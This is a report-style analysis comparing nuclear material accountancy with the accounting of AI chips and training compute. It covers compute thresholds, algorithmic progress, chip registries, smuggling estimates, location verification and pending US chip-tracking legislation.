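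In September 2026 the Board decided to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which had proposed the resolution, called this a step "to satisfy the Board's obligation under the Statute" (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). In November they accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the agency's inability to verify was enough for the Board to act. No other evidence has yet shown what happened to the uranium.

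Even if inspectors return, they might not be able to account for all the material. Suppose they found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg at 60%, and Iran said that the bombing had destroyed the rest. The missing 40.9 kg would be almost exactly one significant quantity. Inspectors could look for uranium in the rubble, but they would find it hard to measure scattered material well enough to rule out that someone had removed a few cylinders. The IAEA also lost its knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production and stocks of uranium ore concentrate after Iran limited monitoring in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022, and it says it will never be able to restore that knowledge. Iran could therefore have centrifuges that the agency has never counted.

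### Material that may legally leave safeguards

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets states withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for use in naval reactors. The state must promise not to use the material for weapons and must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of what it withdraws. The state and the IAEA then agree on how long safeguards will be suspended and what the state will report. The IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to learn its secrets. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

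No state has yet used the provision. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s but cancelled the plan. Australia intends to buy American submarines from the early 2030s and later build its own with Britain. Its partners will supply the reactors as complete, welded units fuelled with highly enriched uranium. Brazil is developing a submarine fuelled with uranium that it enriches itself to below 20%, and its agreement has a similar clause on special procedures for naval fuel. South Korea has gained American support for nuclear-powered submarines, and Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors.

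A submarine reactor holds a large amount of fuel. The exact amount is secret, but 280 kg of uranium enriched to 90% would be ten significant quantities, and the fuel may stay on board for about three decades. Australia and its partners argue that nobody could remove fuel from a welded reactor unit without making the submarine unusable, and they say Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the programme. China has objected that transferring weapons-grade uranium violates the purpose of the NPT.

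Australia is unlikely to build a secret bomb, and the sealed units are a strong safeguard in practice. The precedent is more troubling when applied to a state that enriches its own uranium, because the material would exist as hexafluoride, powder and scrap before it became sealed fuel. If that state withdrew the uranium early in the process, inspectors could not close a material balance for the stages where diversion is easiest. The risk would be much smaller if safeguards continued until the finished fuel entered the submarine and resumed as soon as it came out. The IAEA has been negotiating the details with Australia and Brazil, and its Board will have to consider the arrangements.

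## Why nuclear material can be counted, and how AI compute compares

Inspectors know how much enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025 only because nuclear material has certain properties. Accounting for AI compute in the same way requires knowing which of these properties AI chips have, and which the computation done on them has.

### Six properties of nuclear material

Every nuclear weapon contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. This includes hydrogen bombs, because a fission bomb sets them off. Inspectors who account for these materials therefore cover every bomb design without needing to know the designs. A state also needs several more kilograms of material for each additional bomb.

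Almost nothing that happens in a plant changes the total amount of material, as the enrichment example in the first section showed. This conservation of mass lets an accountant work out how much should be present. If the books show 800 kg and the store holds 792 kg, the other 8 kg must be somewhere else, unless somebody made a measurement or recording error.

Nuclear material also emits radiation that instruments can detect through a container wall, so inspectors can tell a can of plutonium from a dummy. Processing nuclear material leaves particles that a laboratory can analyse years later.

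Few plants can make weapons material. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that few states can enrich or reprocess on an industrial scale, so inspectors know where to concentrate their effort.

Physics determines roughly how much nuclear material is enough for a bomb. The critics who wanted the IAEA to cut its significant quantities to an eighth disagreed with the agency about how skilful a bomb-maker would be, but neither side expected the right quantities to change much from one decade to the next.

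Finally, the operator can calculate how much use in a reactor changes the material. The three fuel assemblies in the earlier example lost 87 kg of uranium and gained 13.8 kg of plutonium, so about 73 kg had split into fission products. Splitting 1.05 g releases about one megawatt-day of heat, so the fuel must have produced about 70,000 megawatt-days, or 50,000 per tonne, which is normal for this type of reactor. Inspectors can compare that figure with the reactor's power records.

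### Does it matter that fuel gets used up?

Nuclear material accountancy mostly does not depend on the material being used up. Inspectors most need a material balance at enrichment, fabrication and reprocessing plants, which consume practically none of it. The accounts at the THORP reprocessing plant showed that 19 tonnes of uranium had gone missing, although the plant had not used up any of it. When a reactor consumes fuel, the ledger records this as one entry, nuclear loss, with a matching entry for the plutonium produced. The common explanation that safeguards work for uranium and would not work for chips because a reactor consumes its fuel, while a chip survives its work, is therefore mostly wrong.

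Consumption makes accounting harder. A haulage company that claims to have burned 1,000 litres of diesel may have sold half of it, and nobody can check by weighing the exhaust. Reactor fuel is easier to check because inspectors can use the fission products and power records to calculate how much the reactor has burned. But this calculation is less accurate than a good measurement, which is probably part of the reason for the shortfall at the Tokai reprocessing plant.

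Vault operators account for gold very well, although nobody consumes it. A substance that nobody could create, destroy or copy would be easy to account for even if it lasted forever.

Because reactors use up fuel, nuclear suppliers have more influence over their customers than chip sellers do. The reactor in the example needs 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, so a country that depends on imported fuel has to stay on good terms with its supplier. A chip will work for years after the sale without anything more from the seller. The nuclear suppliers' greater influence does not make the accounts any more accurate.

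### Chips, chip-hours and trained models

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of chips adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model performs well. Running the finished model (inference) takes much less hardware. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

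A chip is a durable object that an inspector can count, like a fuel assembly. Chips come from a factory, move between owners and end up as scrap, so a stock of them should balance exactly, with no measurement error. They also come from even fewer places than weapons material does. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists the concentration of the chip supply chain as a major difference from uranium, whose sources and processing plants are more spread out. Barnett adds that the industry depends on a handful of suppliers for its memory chips and its most advanced manufacturing machines. Chips therefore suit item accounting, and the next section covers chip registries.

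But hidden chips would be harder to detect than hidden plutonium. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chips are not radioactive, so a radiation detector at a border can't pick them up. Chips do use a lot of electricity when running. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. But Ansari warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent of the particles that centrifuges scatter.

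Used fuel is also very different from fresh fuel, whereas a chip that has spent a month training a model looks the same as one that has been idle. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because both are machines that do work over time. A centrifuge's work, however, leaves evidence in the uranium. Making the 20 tonnes of reactor fuel in the example from 184 tonnes of natural uranium takes about 137,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. An inspector can calculate this from the weights and enrichments of the feed, product and tails, and the IAEA checked South Africa's past production in a similar way. Computation leaves no comparable physical by-product, and although someone who has a trained model can estimate how much computation went into it, the estimate depends on how efficient the developer's methods were.

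A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. It expires whether or not anyone uses it, so nobody can store it or count it later at a stocktaking. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and the hours that its operator records as training, other work and idle time must add up to that total. But the total depends only on the number of chips and the time elapsed, so the records would still add up if the operator recorded a secret training run as idle time. Inspectors who missed a month could count the chips afterwards but could not measure what the chips had done, just as they cannot reconstruct two months of a reactor's operation by counting its fuel.

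The trained model is the hardest part to account for, because anyone who has it can copy it without further training, whereas each additional bomb needs another significant quantity of plutonium. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit connection. Ansari reports that files this large may make an unauthorised copy somewhat easier to notice. But a state that had trained a forbidden model and then deleted it might be unable to prove that no copy remained.

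Developers can also improve an existing model without a large training run. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. Klyman and Piliero point out that many models one generation behind the best are free to download.

| Property | Nuclear material | AI chips and computation |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the dangerous product | Every bomb contains several kilograms | Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but copying one takes none |
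| Conserved | Yes, apart from decay and fission | Chips yes, as countable items; computation and models no |
| Measurable signature | Radiation, and particles left on surfaces | None from a chip that is switched off; heavy power use by a large cluster |
| Few producers | Few enrichment and reprocessing plants | Very few factories for the best chips |
| Amount that matters | Set by physics and roughly constant | Unknown, and smaller every year |
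| Effect of use | Calculable change in the fuel | Chip unchanged, and the chip-hours are gone |

### An amount of compute

An accounting system for compute would need its own version of the significant quantity. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distinguish the total FLOP in a training run, which indicates how capable the model may be, from FLOP per second, the speed of a chip or cluster. They also considered measures of memory and of the connections between chips, but thought these too complex for a clear trigger.

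To convert one into the other, suppose that an H100-class chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. This is an assumption. It is about 40% of the chip's rated speed in a number format common in training, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Then

time in seconds = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, takes 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It would take 39 days at 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, and 19 days at 6 × 10¹⁴. With 10,000 chips at the original speed, it would take 289 days.

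Governments have already set some compute thresholds, but to decide which developers have extra duties, not to detect cheating. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶ FLOP as its reporting threshold.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Barnett does, and want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring above 10²², and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites. At the assumed speed, 16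 hidden H100s could perform an unapproved run of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and say they set the limits low for that reason. Developers have already exceeded the higher limit, using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The IAEA's experts also had to make a judgement, but they could start from the known physics of a bomb, while a compute threshold has no comparable starting point.

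### A deadline for compute

For compute, the closest equivalent of conversion time is the time a hidden cluster needs to finish its training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips takes 29 days, close to the IAEA's one-month detection goal for separated plutonium.

Inspectors cannot pair a fixed number of diverted chips with a fixed deadline, however, as they can with an amount of plutonium. A state with 16 kg of plutonium needs about as long to make weapon parts as a state with 8 kg, but twice as many chips finish a training run in half the time. The amount of computation depends on the number of chips multiplied by the number of days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The table shows how many chips would be needed to complete such a run between two inspections at each of the IAEA's three traditional intervals.

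| Time between checks | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 96,000 chips | 9,600 chips | 960 chips |
| Three months | 32,000 chips | 3,200 chips | 320 chips |
| One year | 7,900 chips | 790 chips | 79 chips |

To prevent a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors who checked the chips once a year would need to detect the loss of about 790 chips. If they checked monthly, they could tolerate nearly 10,000 missing chips.

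These figures assume that the state moves the chips the day after an inspection and has a hidden site ready with power, cooling and networks. This is as pessimistic as the IAEA's assumption that a state already has a secret reprocessing plant. Preparing a hidden site for 96,000 chips would be a large construction project, but 79 chips would fit in an ordinary room with a good electricity supply.

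Missing a deadline would also be more serious for compute. If inspectors discover a theft of plutonium a week after the state has finished the metal parts, somebody can still look for them. If they discover a training run a week after it ended, there may be copies of the model in several countries. The IAEA could accept a detection goal for plutonium metal that is longer than the conversion time. For compute, a deadline longer than the training run would do little to stop the model from spreading, although it might still deter a state that feared exposure.

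### Better algorithms shrink any fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take 10²⁶ / 3² = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. The 100,000 chips would then finish in about three days, and 11,000 chips could do the work in 29 days. A government that left its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer catch a run that produced an equally capable model.

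Estimates of the rate differ a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found an improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Barnett gives 3 to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. Its estimates are higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

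The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Of the four sources he pooled, the one he relied on most gives 3.2, based on the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. This measures efficiency in running models, which may not improve at the same rate as efficiency in training them, though the other three sources concern training. Tadepalli says that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

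The next table applies these rates to a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column shows when 16 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could complete the equivalent run within a year.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after two years | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Years until 16 chips could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Tadepalli, low) | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 43,000 | 15 |
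| 2.5 times (Tadepalli, central) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 7 |
| 3 times (Barnett, low) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 6 |
| 7.5 times (Tadepalli, high) | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 | 3 |
| 60 times (Barnett, high) | 2.8 × 10²² | 28 | 1.5 |

At 60 times a year, a threshold would be obsolete before governments could ratify a treaty. That rate seems too high to plan around, since it is eight times the top of Tadepalli's range. But even his central estimate is equivalent to the significant quantity of plutonium falling from 8 kg to 3.2 kg in one year and to 1.3 kg in the next. At that rate, the eightfold cut that the IAEA's critics wanted would take a little over two years.

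The last column probably overstates the danger from very small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold over ten years for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with the often-quoted estimate of 22,000-fold, or about 2.7 times a year. Some improvements help mainly when a developer already has a lot of computing power. However, these results are weak evidence about the runs that a treaty would cover, because 10¹⁶ FLOP is a billion times smaller than 10²⁵. Sixteen chips may also have too little memory to train a large model at a reasonable speed.

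The same research found that progress came in jumps. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The average yearly rate could therefore mislead a regulator, who might see little change for several years and then have to cut the threshold sharply.

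AI could also speed up the research. Tadepalli examines whether this speedup could become self-sustaining, and it did in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not a probability, but anyone who sets a threshold still has to consider that progress may accelerate.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the threshold regularly. The panel would lower the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than before, and would keep a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament, though the law has no formula for doing so. However, Ansari cites a warning that limits low enough to block attacks with small AI systems would disrupt many ordinary academic and business uses.

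Barnett and Scher et al. both want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. This goes well beyond nuclear safeguards, because the Additional Protocol requires states to report some fuel-cycle research but does not forbid it. Restrictions on research would also be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, but concedes that a state might refuse access to its classified programmes.

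If inspectors had to detect smaller losses, chip accounting would suffer less than plutonium accounting, because counting chips involves no measurement error that could mask a small loss. An inspector could in principle detect one missing chip as reliably as a thousand, though a lower threshold would require visiting more sites and checking larger samples. The method would fail once the number of chips that mattered was smaller than the number that had never been recorded.

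### The dispute over the comparison

Baker makes the most detailed case that the nuclear comparison is useful. He wrote his study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, and it covers only rules for training on very large numbers of specialised chips. Governments would face several problems nuclear inspectors have already dealt with. The equipment has legitimate uses, both firms and states own it, and its owners have secrets to protect. Countries nevertheless agreed to disclose where their nuclear plants were and to let inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuges. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking an AI agreement would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

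Baker recommends substantial preparation. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, so that they could expand it quickly if they later agreed to do so. Baker bases the second recommendation on the IAEA's own gradual growth.

Baker's account of the nuclear record is fair but somewhat favourable. He finds no known major failure where a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol were both in force, and acknowledges that the older system repeatedly missed secret plants. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, so its case does not contradict him, but it shows that a state can choose to leave the stronger system. His rough calculation that AI inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones dates from 2023, before many of today's largest data centres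 existed.

Ansari defends a narrower version of the comparison, arguing that chips do not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. IAEA seals work on the same principle. Ansari offers this as a reply to the common objection that a determined government could defeat any security feature on a chip. A state could tamper with a few chips in a specialised laboratory, but doing it to thousands would be far too expensive. Ansari considers sabotage at the design or manufacturing stage more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

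Horowitz and Kahn (2025), by contrast, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the comparison is fundamentally mistaken. In their view, AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, and it has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium that a group of suppliers can keep from everyone else. They also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They would rather build on existing standards bodies and sector regulators.

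Horowitz and Kahn's argument about inputs is weaker than it looks. Uranium is not scarce either, and suppliers could control weapons material mainly because enrichment and reprocessing plants are hard to build. Factories for advanced chips are also hard to build. Horowitz and Kahn reply that Chinese firms may catch up and that smugglers already move restricted chips in large numbers. These are serious problems, but Pakistan and North Korea also acquired enrichment technology that others wanted to deny them. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing could be too dispersed to support controls by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view, so an agreement that relies on its concentration has limited time to start.

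The argument that the value of compute increases gradually is stronger. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be about as useful as one trained with 10²⁶, so a threshold between them is a convention, much like the 20% enrichment threshold for uranium. The IAEA can use such conventions because a bomb still needs a certain amount of material. No comparable minimum is known for AI, so it is harder to justify any particular threshold to a country that wants to exceed it.

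Klyman and Piliero agree that chips are a physical input that governments can control, but think the important similarities end there. A country can run nuclear power stations without doing the enrichment or reprocessing that a weapon needs, so suppliers can sell it reactor fuel on condition that it does neither. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists design a drug could also help someone make a poison. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules on how states use AI and advance notice of large training runs. Giving notice would be a modest version of what states already do for exports of nuclear material, and would work better if inspectors could check the chips.

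Industry leaders have disagreed about a cruder comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejected the comparison while arguing against limits on chip exports. Both men have a commercial interest in the question. The comparison helps little with accounting, because a chip is closer to a centrifuge than to a bomb, and the IAEA does not keep a material balance of centrifuges.

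Much of the disagreement arises because the writers apply the comparison to different things. Baker writes about chips in large data centres, while Horowitz and Kahn are mostly concerned with the spread of AI itself. Chips are countable and come from few factories, so the comparison works fairly well for an agreement that limits large training runs. It fails for an agreement that tries to track trained models, because an inspector cannot draw up a balance for something its owner can copy at will.

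## Keeping an account of AI chips

AI chips can be counted individually, so a data centre's material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and someone has to resolve any unexplained difference. No international body keeps a register of AI chips yet. Researchers have proposed rules for one that cover most of the steps in nuclear accounting, and some of those steps are much harder than others.

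### Where the account starts

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. One wafer holds about 60 dies the size of the one in Nvidia's H100. A packaging plant joins each working die to stacks of fast memory, and other companies then build the finished chips into servers.

Scher and colleagues want the account to start at fabrication and to cover memory plants, testing, packaging and server assembly. They think this is feasible because the industry is concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three firms dominate the memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Under their draft agreement, a plant that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. They acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain.

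Starting this early has a drawback, because a fab resembles a bulk facility. Nobody knows how many dies work until someone tests them. Suppose a fab makes 600,000 dies from 10,000 wafers, and 30% of them fail. If the operator reports a failure rate of 31%, 6,000 working dies go unrecorded. The operator of a plutonium plant can hide material in the same way by overstating its waste.

Baker suggests three checks on production: instruments on the chip-making machines, tracking of the fab's material purchases, and continuous monitoring of its gates. Gate monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a missile factory. But those inspectors only had to stop vehicles large enough to carry a missile, whereas 6,000 bare dies would fit in a suitcase. Inspectors at a fab would probably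 do better to count the failed dies and watch the operator destroy them.

The account could also start at packaging. By then most faulty dies have been removed, and the plant can give every chip a permanent identifier. But bare dies would stay outside the account, much as yellowcake stays outside full nuclear accounting, and a state with its own packaging plant could make them into uncounted chips. It is probably best to count wafers and dies at the fab and open an entry for each chip at packaging.

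### Telling chips apart and adding them up

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues calls for serial numbers "where available". Baker would go further and require every advanced AI chip to be designed with a unique identifier.

A printed number is easy to copy. A stronger method uses a secret key that the manufacturer stores inside the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's list. A dummy or an ordinary processor can't produce a valid signature. This gives inspectors a quick test for fakes, which partly answers the objection that chips emit no radiation. But the test works only on a chip that is switched on and presented for inspection, so it doesn't help find hidden ones. It also fails if a state can extract the keys.

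Chips also differ in computing power. Scher and colleagues convert them into H100-equivalents by comparing how many operations they can perform per second, which is 989 trillion for an H100 in a common number format. The IAEA does something similar when it weights uranium by its enrichment. A register would therefore need both an exact count of chips and a total in H100-equivalents. The second total depends on the convention used for the conversion, and would change if that convention gave more weight to memory.

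The rules would first need to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's recent processors combine two large dies in one package, and the company has at times counted each die as a separate chip. Without a shared definition, one state could report half as many chips as another for the same hardware.

### Chips already sold

An account that began today would miss every chip already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of these unmonitored chips. They are replying to the common argument that missing them hardly matters, because manufacturers sell so many faster chips that the old ones soon make up a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues seem right, especially since better algorithms allow an old chip to do more each year.

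The draft gives each country 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type, quantity and identity of the chips and how they are connected, and the country would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips but could still own them and use them remotely.

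The draft covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so two standard servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but adding a third in the same building would bring the cluster under the draft. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach the draft's approval threshold in about a week and its ban in two years. These times are about 40% as long as those in the previous section because they assume a faster, less precise number format.

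They also give their opinion of how hard it would be to find sites of different sizes. The table adds the power the chips alone would draw, at 700 watts each.

| H100s at the site | Power | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Probably also easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | Less than 70 kW | May be quite difficult |

For the smaller sites, governments would rely mainly on compulsory reporting and sales records. Suppose manufacturers' records show 1,000,000 chips sold into a country. Owners declare 950,000, and 30,000 more have certificates of destruction. The remaining 20,000 are only 2% of the total, but at the speed assumed in the previous section they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. Investigators would have to trace them through resellers, some of which may no longer exist.

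South Africa's opening inventory was hard to check because the old measurements were poor. Chip sales leave better records, but a state that bought chips through front companies would not appear in them. Scher and colleagues suggest supplementing the records with interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, undercover purchases and payments for chips that owners hand in. They also suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use as much electricity as a large data centre, to check that nobody has converted one to house AI chips.

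The draft could set staged deadlines, for example ten days for sites above 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Inspectors could then begin with the sites easiest to find, but owners of small clusters would have longer to hide them. The draft also leaves "loose" holdings of up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered. It forbids owners to combine these or move them around to avoid monitoring, but 63 such holdings would total just over 1,000 H100-equivalents.

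### How many chips have already gone missing

Published totals for AI chips made and held are estimates, largely based on manufacturers' sales. The number smuggled is even less certain. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s without explaining how they arrived at it.

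The estimates start from the more than ten smuggling schemes that indictments and press investigations have revealed, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, two US research organisations, then used statistical models to estimate how many chips went undetected. Feldgoise points out that nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of smuggling goes undetected. The total would be twice the known number in the first case and ten times in the second.

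By number alone, 450,000 chips would be enough for four clusters that could each finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. But the smuggled chips are of several types and probably in many places. Tavenner compares them more cautiously to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

The biggest known prosecution is from March 2026, when the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that would buy at most about 80,000 chips, and probably fewer because servers contain other expensive parts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped to supply restricted chips to China.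 Neither case shows how many chips have been smuggled in total, but the indictment suggests that a single scheme can be large enough to matter.

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of an opening inventory. The sales records show them in the wrong country, and to declare them, the people who have them would have to admit to breaking the law. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for owners who declared them, at least for the first few months.

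### Following chips from owner to owner

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and Feldgoise says every sale is an opportunity for smuggling. In an accounting system, both parties would report each sale as a transfer. The draft agreement requires 14 days' notice and prior approval for any transfer. Inspectors may watch the transfer, and both countries must coordinate the routing and receipt of international shipments.

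The two reports are easier to match for chips than for uranium, where a small shipper/receiver difference may come from two slightly different scales. If a manufacturer ships 64 servers with eight chips each, or 512 chips, and the buyer reports 504, one server is missing and can be identified by its serial number.

Matching fails if the buyer confirms delivery and then passes the chips on. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want a global registry with an unbroken record of custody, which would include sellers checking who their customers are and checks on where the chips are after the sale. Customs data could also reveal imports that exceed what a country's declared data centres need.

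CSET's researchers compared five ways of checking a chip's location: on-site inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network or signal timing. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and signal timing, known as ping-based verification, met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, in which on-site inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

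A ping measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out China. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the signal cannot travel faster than light. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Malaysia or in southern China, so it would not show whether the chip was in China.

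The method's limits matter more for a treaty than for export controls. It locates a chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, and a government would have much greater means of extracting the key than a smuggler would. It also cannot locate a chip that is offline. CSET's cost comparison concerns smuggling, and a state that controls its own networks and data centres would be much harder to check, so inspectors would still have to visit.

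### What the law requires so far

The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology.

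Nvidia has since partly settled the argument. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) gives the company's figure of more than 100,000 chips covered by the tool, less than a quarter of the number estimated above to have been smuggled over two years. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool may discourage cloud providers from passing on chips, but it does little about chips that a reseller sold to a fictitious customer.

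As of early December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026) that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If it passed, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Separately, the Commerce Department said in November that it would restrict shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

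*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises two objections to the version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The first is that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The second is that the permitted methods include "periodic on-site audits or inventories", which don't have to be unannounced, so a company could borrow chips for the day of a visit. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the second objection fits the IAEA's experience with random inspections. The department could still address it by requiring unannounced visits in its rules.

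The bill resembles the IAEA's old item-specific agreements more than comprehensive safeguards. It attaches conditions to particular exports and does not cover chips that stay in the United States or come from a Chinese factory. The committee's text covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it apparently would not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its present owner. If so, the bill would not provide an opening inventory.

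### Checking the stock

Inspectors would check a declared site using the same sampling plan as for the store of plutonium containers. In Baker's description, which follows an earlier proposal by Yonadav Shavit, inspectors pick identifiers at random from the register, the operator shows them those chips, and they check that each is the right one. To have a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 1,000 chips from a site of 100,000, the earlier formula gives 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) = 230 checks.

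| Missing chips that matter | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one missing | Time at five minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24 | 2 hours |
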